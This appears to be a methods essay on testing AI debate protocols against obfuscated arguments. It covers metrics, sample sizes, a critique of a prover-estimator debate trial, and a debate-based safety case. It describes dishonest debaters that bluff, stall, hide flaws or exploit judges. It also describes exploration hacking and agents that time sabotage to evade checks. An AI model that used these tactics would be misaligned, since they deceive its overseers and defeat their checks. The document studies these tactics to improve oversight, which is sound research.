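
| Experiment | Main change in the arguments | Published transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, 2023 | Better choice of evidence, with about the same amount of quotation | Samples from the strongest debater |
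| Reading comprehension, 2024 | Nearly twice as many quoted words | Complete sample debates |
| Code, puzzles and proofs, 2026 | More critiques with a claimed counterexample | A few critiques |
| Mathematics with Qwen, 2026 | Harsher critiques and last-turn reversals | 20 random questions at six stages of training |
| Mathematics at DeepMind, 2026 | Impersonation without a critic, and bluffs and minor objections with one | Five selected cases |

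The transcripts are not enough to tell whether any debater was also learning to obfuscate. Selected examples do not show how common a behavior is. The random sample from the Qwen experiment is more useful, but the limit on reasoning and the easy problems left little room for a large argument.

Researchers could investigate this by saving every argument from several stages of training and giving the wrong ones that won to a separate solver with a fixed amount of compute, as in the check for hidden flaws. If the solver finds the errors as often late in training as early on, the debater has probably only become more persuasive. If it finds them less often but still marks the conclusions as wrong, the debater is learning to hide its errors. Length alone is a poor measure of how well an argument hides errors, because a long argument can consist of one obvious mistake and many assurances that it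 is correct.

### Matching effort between the sides

A weakly trained honest debater would make any protocol look bad. In the 2023 experiment at Anthropic, differences in strength between the honest and dishonest debaters seriously affected the judge's accuracy, although training the judge reduced the effect.

Two debaters can differ in strength even when they are the same model. DeepMind's proposer and critic shared all their weights, but without a word limit the critic still won almost every debate. It spoke second and could adapt its attack to the solution. In the selection experiment, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. The critic often had to raise and withdraw several supposed flaws in front of the judge before it found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. If the honest debater is the critic, researchers may blame the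 protocol for losses caused by turning off hidden reasoning.

Some answers are also easier to defend than others. Arnesen and colleagues therefore had each pair of models debate every question twice, switching sides the second time, and averaged the judge's confidence over both debates.

Giving both sides the same number of training steps or candidate arguments is a reasonable start. But one side's task may take longer to learn, so it is better to train each side against a fixed copy of the other until the side being trained stops improving. Kenton and colleagues ran a related check, pairing proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%.

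The honest debater also has to remain honest. If it is rewarded only for winning, it may learn to invent quotations or bluff, as DeepMind's critic did. The experiment would then compare two dishonest debaters, one of which has the right answer. Experimenters should check the honest debater's statements and penalize false ones.

For each side, they should report:

- the model used, and whether the two sides share weights
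- the number of training updates, or of candidate arguments per turn
- the limits on hidden reasoning, visible text and tools
- how much work went into its prompt
- its win rate against a fixed set of opponents, separately for correct and incorrect answers

The same applies to baseline prompts. The researchers in the July 2026 experiment acknowledged that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the judge-alone baseline.

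Testing several combinations of effort is more informative than a single matched comparison. For example, each side could choose from 1, 4 or 16 candidate arguments, which gives nine combinations. If the dishonest debater wins only when it has 16 candidates and the honest debater has one, unequal effort may explain the result. If it still wins with one prepared argument against 16 candidate replies, lack of effort probably doesn't explain the honest side's loss. The experimenter can then check whether any of the 16 replies identified the flaw. If one did and the judge ignored it, the judge is the weak point, but if none did, the argument may be obfuscated.

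## What to measure and how many debates to run

A test of obfuscation has to report two error rates together. The false acceptance rate is the share of obfuscated arguments that win. The false rejection rate is the share of matched honest arguments (correct ones of the same size and shape) that lose when the opponent says only that there must be a flaw somewhere. The table shows both rates for five imaginary protocols, each tested on 100 obfuscated arguments and 100 matched honest ones.

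| Protocol | Obfuscated arguments that win | Matched honest arguments that lose | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every long argument | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Accepts every long argument | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 5% | 35% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Trusting | 35% | 5% | 80% | 0.80 |

A protocol that rejects every long argument never accepts an obfuscated one, but it also can't confirm a correct answer that needs a long argument. An experimenter who tested it only on obfuscated arguments would mistakenly think it had solved the problem.

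To measure false rejections, the experimenter has to tell the dishonest opponent to make the vague charge. If the opponent invents a specific error instead, the judge can check it, so the experimenter should count those losses separately. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator makes the vague charge by rating every subclaim a little too low. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob makes it by showing that the argument's sensitivity is above the cap. When a correct argument loses this way, the loss still counts as a false rejection, even though the protocol worked as designed, because the developer loses a correct answer.

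### Accuracy, macro-F1 and area under the curve

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of arguments. With 90 obfuscated arguments and 10 honest ones, a protocol that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Even with equal numbers of each, a cautious protocol that rejects many correct answers can have the same accuracy as a trusting one that rewards many lies.

Macro-F1 is better at detecting a judge who always gives the same verdict. In the 90-to-10 case, the protocol that rejects everything scores only 0.47. But macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish the cautious protocol from the trusting one, and it can be higher for one judge than another when both are guessing. A reader raised this second problem with Elasky and colleagues. If half the arguments are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40.

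In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that in one of their programming experiments, a judge who accepted solutions at random, but as often as the real judge did, would have scored 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. Guessing therefore explains about one point of the 14-point difference they measured. They also computed Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. J is 0 for any judge who guesses, however often the judge says yes. It is 0.6 for both the cautious and the trusting protocol.

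The choice of measure can greatly change the size of a result. In the same experiment, debate raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. The gains differ because most of the solutions were correct, and debate mainly helped with the wrong ones.

Area under the curve uses the judge's confidence instead of the verdict. Here it is the chance that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen honest argument than in a randomly chosen obfuscated one. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) gives the method. Applied here, it averages over every pair of one honest and one obfuscated argument, counting 1 if the judge is more confident in the honest one, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives three honest arguments 90%, 70%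 and 40%, and three obfuscated ones 60%, 40% and 20%. The nine pairs add up to 7.5, so the area is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) points out that the area under the ROC curve does not change if a judge's scores all shift or stretch by the same amount, so it can show whether an overcautious judge can still tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. But if the judge gives every honest argument 20% and every obfuscated one 10%, the area is a perfect 1.0 even though a 50% cutoff rejects them all. The experimenter could lower the cutoff, but should choose the new one using a separate set of arguments.

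*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that experiments should measure how much more a truthful system earns than a lying one, rather than judge accuracy. It proposes taking the logarithm of the judge's belief in the truthful system and subtracting the logarithm of its belief in the lying one. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. This captures the incentive to be honest, but it can hide false rejections. With beliefs of 0.02 and 0.01, the difference rises to 0.69, although the judge almost never believes the truthful system. None of these summaries can replace the two error rates.

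### Why the dishonest side won

After a dishonest win, the experimenter can privately ask the honest debater whether the conclusion is wrong and, if so, which step is false.

| Knows the conclusion is wrong | Can name the false step | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ignorance |
| Yes | Yes | Judging failure |
| Yes | No | Obfuscation |

Ignorance means the question was too hard for the debater. It should not occur if the experimenter told both debaters the correct answer in advance. A judging failure means the debate needs a better judge or a clearer explanation. It can also result from a debater exploiting the judge, as in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues. Only failures caused by obfuscation test what the newer protocols are supposed to fix.

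The experimenter should ask a copy of the debater these questions and give it the same amount of compute as in the debate, since more compute might let it find a step it could not have found during the debate. A single correct answer could be a guess, so the experimenter should ask each question several times.

Asking how likely each step is to be false is more informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both debaters read an argument step by step and comparing the probabilities they give each claim. A debater facing an obfuscated argument should give every step almost the same probability of being false. A reader of Barnes and Christiano noticed this pattern in their ball-on-a-string tree, where the honest side's probabilities were those anyone would assign knowing only that the conclusion was false.

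A debater's score can be −log₂ s, where s is the share of its total doubt that it places on the false step. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers it still needs to find that step. If the debater spreads its doubt evenly over 1,024 steps, the score is 10. If it has narrowed the search to 32 equally suspicious steps, the score is 5. If it knows which step is false, the score is close to 0.

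The experimenter should ask the honest debater in every debate, including those it wins, whether it can find the flaw in the dishonest side's argument. Suppose the dishonest side wins 40 of 200 debates, 24 of them through obfuscation. If the honest debater could not find the flaw in 150 debates, obfuscation succeeded in 16% of those. If it could not find the flaw in only 30, obfuscation succeeded in 80% of those, and its success rate across all 200 debates was just 12% mostly because the other flaws were easy to find.

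Some protocols also need several runs to reach a verdict. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a dishonest Alice will often win a single run because Bob happens to draw a true subclaim. The experimenter should therefore treat all the runs on one argument as one debate.

### Stalling

A dishonest debater can also win by using up the available time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a simple model of this. The world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each one but stops listening after a fixed number of arguments.

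Suppose the correct answer is 1. The dishonest debater reveals that a number x is exactly 1, which was very unlikely in advance. This would make the answer 0 unless another number, y, is also exactly 1. The judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to spend a round revealing y to bring it back up. In a harder version, k other numbers must all be 1 for the answer to remain 1, so the honest debater needs k rounds to rebut a single argument. If k is 10 and the dishonest debater makes three such arguments, the honest debater needs 30 rounds to reply, so it loses a 20-round debate even though it knows how to rebut every argument.

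The two questions would classify a loss caused by stalling as a judging failure, because the honest debater can name the problem in private. The experimenter can separate stalling from the judge's mistakes by replaying the debate with more rounds. If stalling caused the loss, the honest side should then win. Extra rounds should not help much against an obfuscated argument unless the debaters get enough of them to search it.

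Short debates can cause false rejections too. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a claim is true only if K features are all 1, and each feature is as likely to be 0 as 1. When the honest debater has shown that all but two of the features are 1, the judge gives the claim only a 25% chance. An honest argument with 100 necessary steps could therefore lose because the debate ended after 98. The experimenter should replay these losses with more rounds as well.

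Kovařík and Carey also propose a low-effort check, which is to reverse the debaters' speaking order and treat a large change in the result as a warning sign. In their model, if the judge ends at 30% with one order and 70% with the other under optimal play, the debate can be off by at least 20 percentage points. This check can reveal an unfair advantage from having the last word, but it may miss obfuscation completely, because an obfuscated argument can win in either order.

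### How the honest side's work grows

An honest debater may beat a 64-step argument by checking all 64 steps, so a test at one size can't show whether the protocol helped or the debater just had enough computing power to check everything. The experimenter has to test several argument sizes and, at each one, find the smallest computing budget for the honest debater that keeps both error rates below chosen limits. The experimenter can then report how this budget grows with argument size, relative to the dishonest debater's budget.

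In a recursive debate, the dishonest side only has to write the splits along one path. Doubling a tree from 1,024 final steps to 2,048 adds one split to the dishonest side's work, but doubles the work of an honest opponent who has to search the tree. If the dishonest side must write out every step, as in doubly-efficient debate, doubling the argument roughly doubles the work on both sides, so the ratio of their work stays about the same.

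In theory, the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* needs a number of runs proportional to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ is the sensitivity. An argument with q subclaims per split has q^d final steps, so the number of runs grows as the number of final steps raised to the power log ρ / log q. With 99 subclaims per split and a sensitivity of 4, this power is about 0.30, so an argument with four times as many final steps needs only about 1.5 times as many runs. If every split is a two-way conjunction, the power is 1, the same as for search.

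The corresponding figure for prover-estimator debate is less favorable. For a fixed number of subclaims per split, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's work that grows with d²/η². The dishonest prover's margin η must shrink with the honest prover's reward, which falls by a factor of ρ with each level, so each added level multiplies the bound by about ρ², or 16 when ρ is 4. With 99 subclaims per split, the bound grows as roughly the 0.60 power of the number of steps. With two-way conjunctions the power is 2, which is worse than checking every step. These are proven upper limits, and a trained estimator may need far less work.

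The table shows how the honest side's budget would grow under these predictions, with the budget for 64 final steps set to 1.

| Final steps | Exhaustive search | Power of 0.60 | Power of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 12 | 3.5 |

If the experiment used only the two smallest sizes, ordinary noise could hide the difference between search and a protocol that works. At 4,096 steps, search takes 18 times as much work as the 0.30 curve predicts.

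### A positive control

Before concluding that a new protocol works, the experimenter should run the same arguments through an ordinary recursive debate with the same debaters, judge and budgets. If the dishonest side loses there too, ordinary debate already handles those arguments, and the test doesn't show that the new protocol is an improvement.

In the control, the dishonest debater should win almost every debate over a ten-level tree with one false leaf. If it wins only 30% of the time, the honest debater may be finding the false leaf, the judge may be reacting to the style of the arguments, or the dishonest debater may be revealing that it is dishonest.

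If the experimenter keeps only the arguments that won the control, they should run a second recursive debate on those arguments and compare the new protocol's results with that. Suppose each of 400 dishonest arguments has a 60% chance of winning any recursive debate. About 240 will win the first time. If the new protocol makes no difference, about 60% of those will win again under it. Compared with the first debate, the protocol would seem to have cut the dishonest win rate from 100% to 60%.

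The matched honest arguments should also go through the control, ordinary recursive debate. Every path through a correct argument ends at a true step, so an accurate judge should accept nearly all of these arguments. Any increase in false rejections under the new protocol is the downside of its protection against obfuscation.

It also helps to run some debates in which the honest debater knows where the planted flaw is. The honest debater should then win nearly every time in ordinary recursive debate. If it doesn't, either the judge is too weak for the test or the debater cannot explain the flaw.

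### Published measures and derived ones

Researchers have used several of these measures, though not on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The others follow from the definition of an obfuscated argument or from theorems about the protocols. No published debate experiment appears to combine these measures.

| Measure | Origin |
|---|---|
| False acceptances and rejections, macro-F1, balanced accuracy, Youden's J | Used for debates about ordinary solutions by Elasky and colleagues |
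| Area under the curve | Used for other tasks in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* and *When No Benchmark Exists* |
| Difference in log belief | Proposed in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* |
| Effect of speaking order | Proposed from a mathematical model by Kovařík and Carey |
| Growth of the honest side's work | Derived from theorems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
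| Error rates on matched arguments, private diagnosis, positive control | Derived from the definition by Barnes and Christiano |

### How many debates

If the dishonest side wins none of 300 independent debates, its true win rate could still be about 1%. If the true win rate is p, the chance of no wins in n debates is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives p = 0.99%, the upper 95% confidence bound. With no wins, this bound is roughly 3/n. With one dishonest win in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

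Perfect results on small tests are much weaker evidence. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* reports 15 correct classifications out of 15, and notes that the true accuracy could still be as low as 80%. To show that the dishonest win rate is below 0.1%, an experimenter needs about 3,000 debates with no dishonest wins. Running that many may be worthwhile if developers plan to use the protocol in training, since a 1% win rate over a million debates would reward about 10,000 obfuscated arguments. The bound applies only to arguments like those in the test, so a better-trained debater might find others that win more often.

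Comparing two protocols usually takes more debates than people expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two true win rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of debates needed under each protocol is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 50% and 60%, this gives 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, and the table uses that version.

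| True win rates | Debates per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |

Testing two protocols on obfuscated and honest arguments at four sizes makes 16 conditions, or 6,208 debates at 388 per condition. Model judges can handle that many, but researchers using human judges would probably have to look for larger differences or test fewer sizes.

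Using the same arguments under both protocols reduces the number of debates needed, because some arguments are easier to defend than others under either protocol. Suppose the rates are again 50% and 60%, and 30% of the arguments win under one protocol but not the other. The experimenter then needs about 234 arguments, each debated once under each protocol, or 468 debates instead of 776.

### Debates that share a question

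These calculations assume that the debates are independent, but repeated debates on the same question are not. An argument that fools the honest debater once will probably do so again. If each question is debated m times and the outcomes of two debates on the same question have correlation r, the effective number of debates is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose an experimenter runs 300 debates, ten on each of 30 questions, and r is 0.3. The divisor is 3.7, so the 300 debates provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. With no dishonest wins, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.6%. The experimenter can't estimate r from these results, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 30 questions, which raises the bound to 9.5%.

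Running more debates on the same questions soon adds little information. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes of debates on the same question, even an unlimited number of debates would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. It is better to write more questions and debate each of them once or twice under each protocol. The questions can also be related to each other. All 106 questions in the fact-checking experiment described earlier were about the same three fictional worlds, and 300 factoring arguments with different numbers all use the same trick.

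The experimenter can use a paired bootstrap to get an interval for the difference between two protocols. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the debates on each question together, and recalculate the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Elasky and colleagues used this method to compare debate with consultancy. For the Gemini pair on 120 logic puzzles, the interval for the gain in accuracy ran from 5.0 to 17.5 points. For the larger Qwen pair on 976 programming problems, it was much narrower, from 5.2 to 9.7.

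## A trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in 2025, they wrote that the biggest empirical question was how to design a training setup that could demonstrate the theory's predictions. They suspected that the protocol as written was too restrictive for this. Guan and Hou (2026) reported in *When Debate Fails* what they describe as the first end-to-end trial with language models. The estimator's probabilities stayed poor, and the prover hardly changed.

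### The setup

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset used in several earlier debate experiments. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer to a question about a passage is correct. The prover and the estimator narrow this claim down to a subclaim simple enough for an oracle to decide. Guan and Hou used two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, as the oracle in place of a human judge. They had the oracle check each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

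Guan and Hou started the prover and the estimator as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and then trained them separately. They also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In each iteration, they ran three debates on every claim in a batch.

They trained the estimator in every iteration to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. In every fifth iteration they also trained the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. They penalized the prover for drifting far from the starting model.

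The main run had at most 100 iterations, so the prover had only about 20 updates. The largest model ran for 120 iterations, which took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

### Rewards that differ from the protocol's

In the protocol, rewards are zero-sum and the judge rules only on the last subclaim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the oracle's true-or-false labels for the subclaims. They reasoned that the estimator should be truthful in theory, so they could train it directly for accuracy.

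The Brier score makes the estimator's task easier than the protocol's reward does. Suppose 70% of the final subclaims of a certain kind are true. Under the Brier score, the estimator does best by estimating 70%, whatever the prover does. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it estimates 70% and 0.30 if it estimates 100%. Under the protocol's reward, an estimator facing a prover that always answers "too low" would gain 0.30 on average by estimating 100%. That reward favors 70% only if the prover would detect the exaggeration and switch to "too high".

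But debate is meant for questions where nobody can label the claims near the top of the tree. An oracle that can label every subclaim about a story could probably answer the original question too. So even if the estimator had learned well, the trial would not have shown whether the protocol's own reward is enough to train it.

The prover's reward was also different. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want practical experiments to keep the reward for predicting the direction of the estimator's inconsistencies. Guan and Hou describe rewarding the prover for finding subclaims the estimator gets wrong and for splits that lead to correct final answers. They mention neither a consistency check nor a step where the prover calls an estimate "too high" or "too low", so the theorems do not predict what this prover should have learned.

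### Almost no learning

For comparison, Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 held-out questions without training either model. The Brier scores varied widely. A few were exactly zero, the best possible score, in cases where the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. These failures made the untrained estimator look better than it was.

With training, the scores had fewer extreme spikes but did not steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou do not report what share of the subclaims were true. If about 60% were, an estimator that called every subclaim true would have been just as accurate.

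The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs had moved from the starting model's, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. With the two larger models, the Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

Under the protocol's own reward, a prover can avoid losses by always calling the estimate about right. It should also be able to beat a very uncertain estimator. If the estimator gives the final subclaim 50%, a prover that correctly identifies it as true or false gains half a point. The low rewards therefore probably reflect a weak prover rather than an estimator that was hard to exploit.

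The average reward also mixes debates that started from right answers with debates that started from wrong ones. The theory predicts that a dishonest prover defending a wrong answer will earn almost nothing, so a reward near zero would be a good result in those debates. Guan and Hou took answers from a model or from the multiple-choice options. If they had drawn them at random from QuALITY's four options, three quarters of the starting claims would have been false, and averaging would have hidden most of any reward that honest provers earned.

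A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows another problem. The first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the final subclaim was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage in its prompt. When subclaims are this loosely connected, the oracle can judge the last one correctly without providing any evidence about the original answer.

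### A structural failure or weak learners?

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not a result of model size or implementation. They think gradient-based training, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, may not teach models to be honest even when the rewards favor honesty in theory. This could well be true of prover-estimator debate, but their trial is weak evidence for it.

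The estimator learned from labeled examples through ordinary supervised learning, and its score did not depend on beating the prover. Its failure to improve therefore cannot show that the game's incentives are hard to learn.

The prover had little opportunity to learn because it had few updates, a penalty for changing, and rewards that Guan and Hou describe as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. GRPO also had only three debates per claim to compare. If the reward were simply a win or a loss and the prover won 10% of the time, all three debates would end the same way about 73% of the time, and the prover would learn nothing from them.

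Guan and Hou acknowledge many of these problems. They list small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct training on how to split claims as limitations. They also say that the setup failed to learn even without an adversary, and that it is still unknown whether larger versions would be a better test. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with their claim that scale is not the explanation.

The failure of the larger models suggests that going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters is not enough. But all three sizes had the same kind of oracle and the same unguided splitting, and 8 billion parameters is still small. Arnesen and colleagues got a model of that size to debate much better on the same dataset after first training it on existing debates, which Guan and Hou did not do. Kenton and colleagues also got useful learning from debate with a larger model. These results show that gradient-based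 training can improve debaters, but not that prover-estimator debate would work, because neither protocol required calibrated probabilities for subclaims.

The evidence of a structural problem would be stronger if a prover and an estimator each learned well against a fixed opponent, but got worse or cycled between strategies when trained together. Guan and Hou did not get either model to learn reliably.

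They also write in the abstract that the models converged to strategies that "exploit estimator weaknesses", which is inconsistent with the prover barely changing. They describe two baselines, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no results for either. They do not report how often the trained system answered held-out questions correctly, so it is unclear whether prover-estimator debate did any worse than the alternatives.

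### Obfuscation remains untested

Guan and Hou did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They expect obfuscation to arise in long chains of dependent subclaims, and their debates were too shallow to contain such chains. They had planned to check whether a calibrated estimator prevents the prover from obfuscating, but they never had one. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

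This trial shares a weakness with the experiments run since the original debates, which Irving complained in 2025, in the comments on the post with Brown-Cohen, were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem."

Nobody appears to have since published a replication, a reply or a larger trial of prover-estimator debate. In related work, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps a judge notice deliberate sabotage in AI safety research. It has so far found little or no benefit over a lone judge.

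### A checklist for the next trial

Guan and Hou propose solving the problems one at a time and testing obfuscation last. They give few conditions for stopping, so most of the stopping rules in this checklist are inferred from how the protocol works.

1. **Check the oracle.** Guan and Hou suggest starting with final subclaims that a program can verify, such as whether a passage contains a certain quotation. The experimenter should compare the oracle with the known answers, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, makes a similar point about majority votes: if all the votes share a blind spot, adding more does not help. Stop if the oracle's error rate is not well below the honest prover's guaranteed reward. With a stability factor of 4 and two levels of splitting, that reward is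 1/64, or about 1.6%. The honest prover in the proof always says "too low" about a true subclaim, so against an estimate of 100% it loses a full point whenever the oracle wrongly rejects the subclaim. An error rate of 1.6% would cancel the whole guaranteed reward.

2. **Check the decompositions.** Before any training, collect splits from a prompted model and measure whether the subclaims bear on their parent claim. Guan and Hou suggest using text similarity or a model that tests whether one statement follows from another. Similarity alone is a poor test, since "Anna left by train" and "Anna did not leave by train" are very similar. A stricter test is whether the correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the parent. If 80% of splits pass, only about 51% of three-level paths are sound throughout. Guan and Hou would discard bad splits, and also try restricting subclaims to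 a few types, such as quotations and contradictions. Stop if most complete paths still contain a bad split.

3. **Calibrate the estimator.** Train it on the good splits before it faces a prover that is learning, and test it on a fixed set of other subclaims. If 60% of those are true, an estimator that always says 60% has a Brier score of 0.24. Stop if the trained estimator cannot clearly beat that score. The test set has to be fairly large. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 independent subclaims and about 1.5 with 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking probabilities from repeated samples or from the model's own probabilities for the words "true" and "false". This would avoid most of the invalid answers that distorted the baseline.

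4. **Train the two together.** First freeze the estimator and give it a deliberate error, such as rating one kind of subclaim 20 points too low. Stop if the prover cannot learn to exploit this, because it would then put no useful pressure on a learning estimator. When joint training begins, the estimator should switch from the oracle's labels to the protocol's zero-sum reward. Guan and Hou recommend many estimator updates for each prover update, a slower learning rate for the prover and a stricter penalty for drifting. The stricter penalty seems a strange remedy for a prover that hardly moved, though it may help once the prover starts learning. Stop if the estimator's calibration on the test set gets worse, or if the prover earns no more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

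5. **Introduce obfuscated arguments.** Guan and Hou recommend deep trees, hidden flaws, and branches that differ greatly in how much work they take to check. Run the positive control first, and stop if the dishonest side usually loses in ordinary recursive debate.

The second debater in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* follows a fixed calculation, so an experimenter using that protocol could skip the third and fourth steps. The experimenter would still need to check the oracle and the decompositions, because a random choice among unrelated subclaims would not expose a wrong answer.

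## What results would show that a protocol works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes their sketch in a list of research on alignment safety cases, none of which had been formally peer reviewed.

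### From a debate game to a deployed model

In the sketch, an AI company uses an AI agent to do some of its own research, and the main worry is that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper and reset the data center. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

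1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because developers keep putting the agent's answers and actions through debates and retraining it on the results.
4. An agent that makes so few errors cannot do unacceptable damage in this setting.

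Each claim rests on smaller ones. The table shows the evidence that Buhl and colleagues ask for and the condition each step mainly depends on.

| Step | Evidence needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play near equilibrium | A proof | Training reaches equilibrium |
| Training has settled down | Shrinking gains from further training, and outputs that look reasonable | Training reaches equilibrium |
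| The debaters have not missed a much better strategy | Evidence that they have explored the strategies with high rewards | Training reaches equilibrium |
| A debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof | Obfuscated arguments lose |
| Examining every argument would give true answers | Theoretical arguments, trial debates with people, tests of the model that imitates them, and evidence of stability | The judge is reliable |
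| The error rate stays low during use | Checks that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy | All three conditions |
| A few errors cannot add up to serious harm | Threat modeling, and a calculation of how many bad actions are likely | The error rate is as low as claimed |

A test with hidden flaws mainly concerns the step from a single debate to the full set of arguments. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof for that step, and an experiment can check whether trained models and real judges meet the proof's assumptions.

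The evidence on training is weaker. Buhl and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist for solving games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They also worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a counterargument it does not want people to learn about. As one check, they suggest freezing one debater, training the other further, and seeing whether the frozen debater's reward falls. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the center of research on scalable oversight.

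The step about the judge requires that people judge the final subclaims correctly and that the model standing in for them during training give the answers they would. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but systematic ones will not.

A low error rate may not be enough if the agent can choose when to make its errors. UK AISI's research agenda notes that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case the model controls when they happen. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions occurred at random, the chance of sabotage in at least one of 100 runs would be about 1 in 90,000. An agent that made the same 100 bad actions across those runs could choose to put ten of them in one run. Retraining helps only if the debates catch the bad actions,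 and an obfuscated argument could prevent that.

The sketch also includes a final check in which developers use a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If five debates each had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 times. But an obfuscated argument that wins once will probably win again, so the chances may not be independent. The check would also reject some correct papers. Even with a 90% chance of passing each debate independently, a correct paper would pass all five only 59% of the time.

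Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### A clear advantage for honesty or a significant gain

The OpenAI team that began the human debates in 2019 wanted honesty to have a large, systematic advantage, with judges right more than 90% of the time. Most later experiments instead test whether debate does significantly better than a baseline. In the mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate reached a higher peak accuracy than training on the judge's votes alone, although the difference was only about two percentage points.

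A significant gain is a good reason to prefer debate to that baseline for similar tasks and models, but it does not show that honesty is the best strategy. Suppose obfuscated arguments win on 100 of 1,000 questions, and a new protocol raises accuracy on the other 900 from 90% to 95%. Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 85.5%, a statistically significant gain, but obfuscated arguments still win on all 100 of those questions. Since training reinforces whatever wins, the debaters could learn to use obfuscated arguments more often.

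A large advantage for honesty is better evidence of what training would reward, provided the dishonest side seriously tried to win. Even then, a 10% failure rate may be far too high for a deployed system. The safety case needs an upper limit on the error rate near equilibrium, which neither standard provides.

For now, these results mostly inform decisions about research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

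### Interpreting the main outcomes

The most informative experiment runs obfuscated arguments and matched honest ones through both ordinary recursive debate and the new protocol. The experimenter should decide in advance which win rates count as success or failure for the obfuscated arguments. For example, the attack might count as successful if it wins more than 80% of debates, and as a failure if the upper confidence bound on its win rate is below 5%. The experimenter should report anything in between as a partial result.

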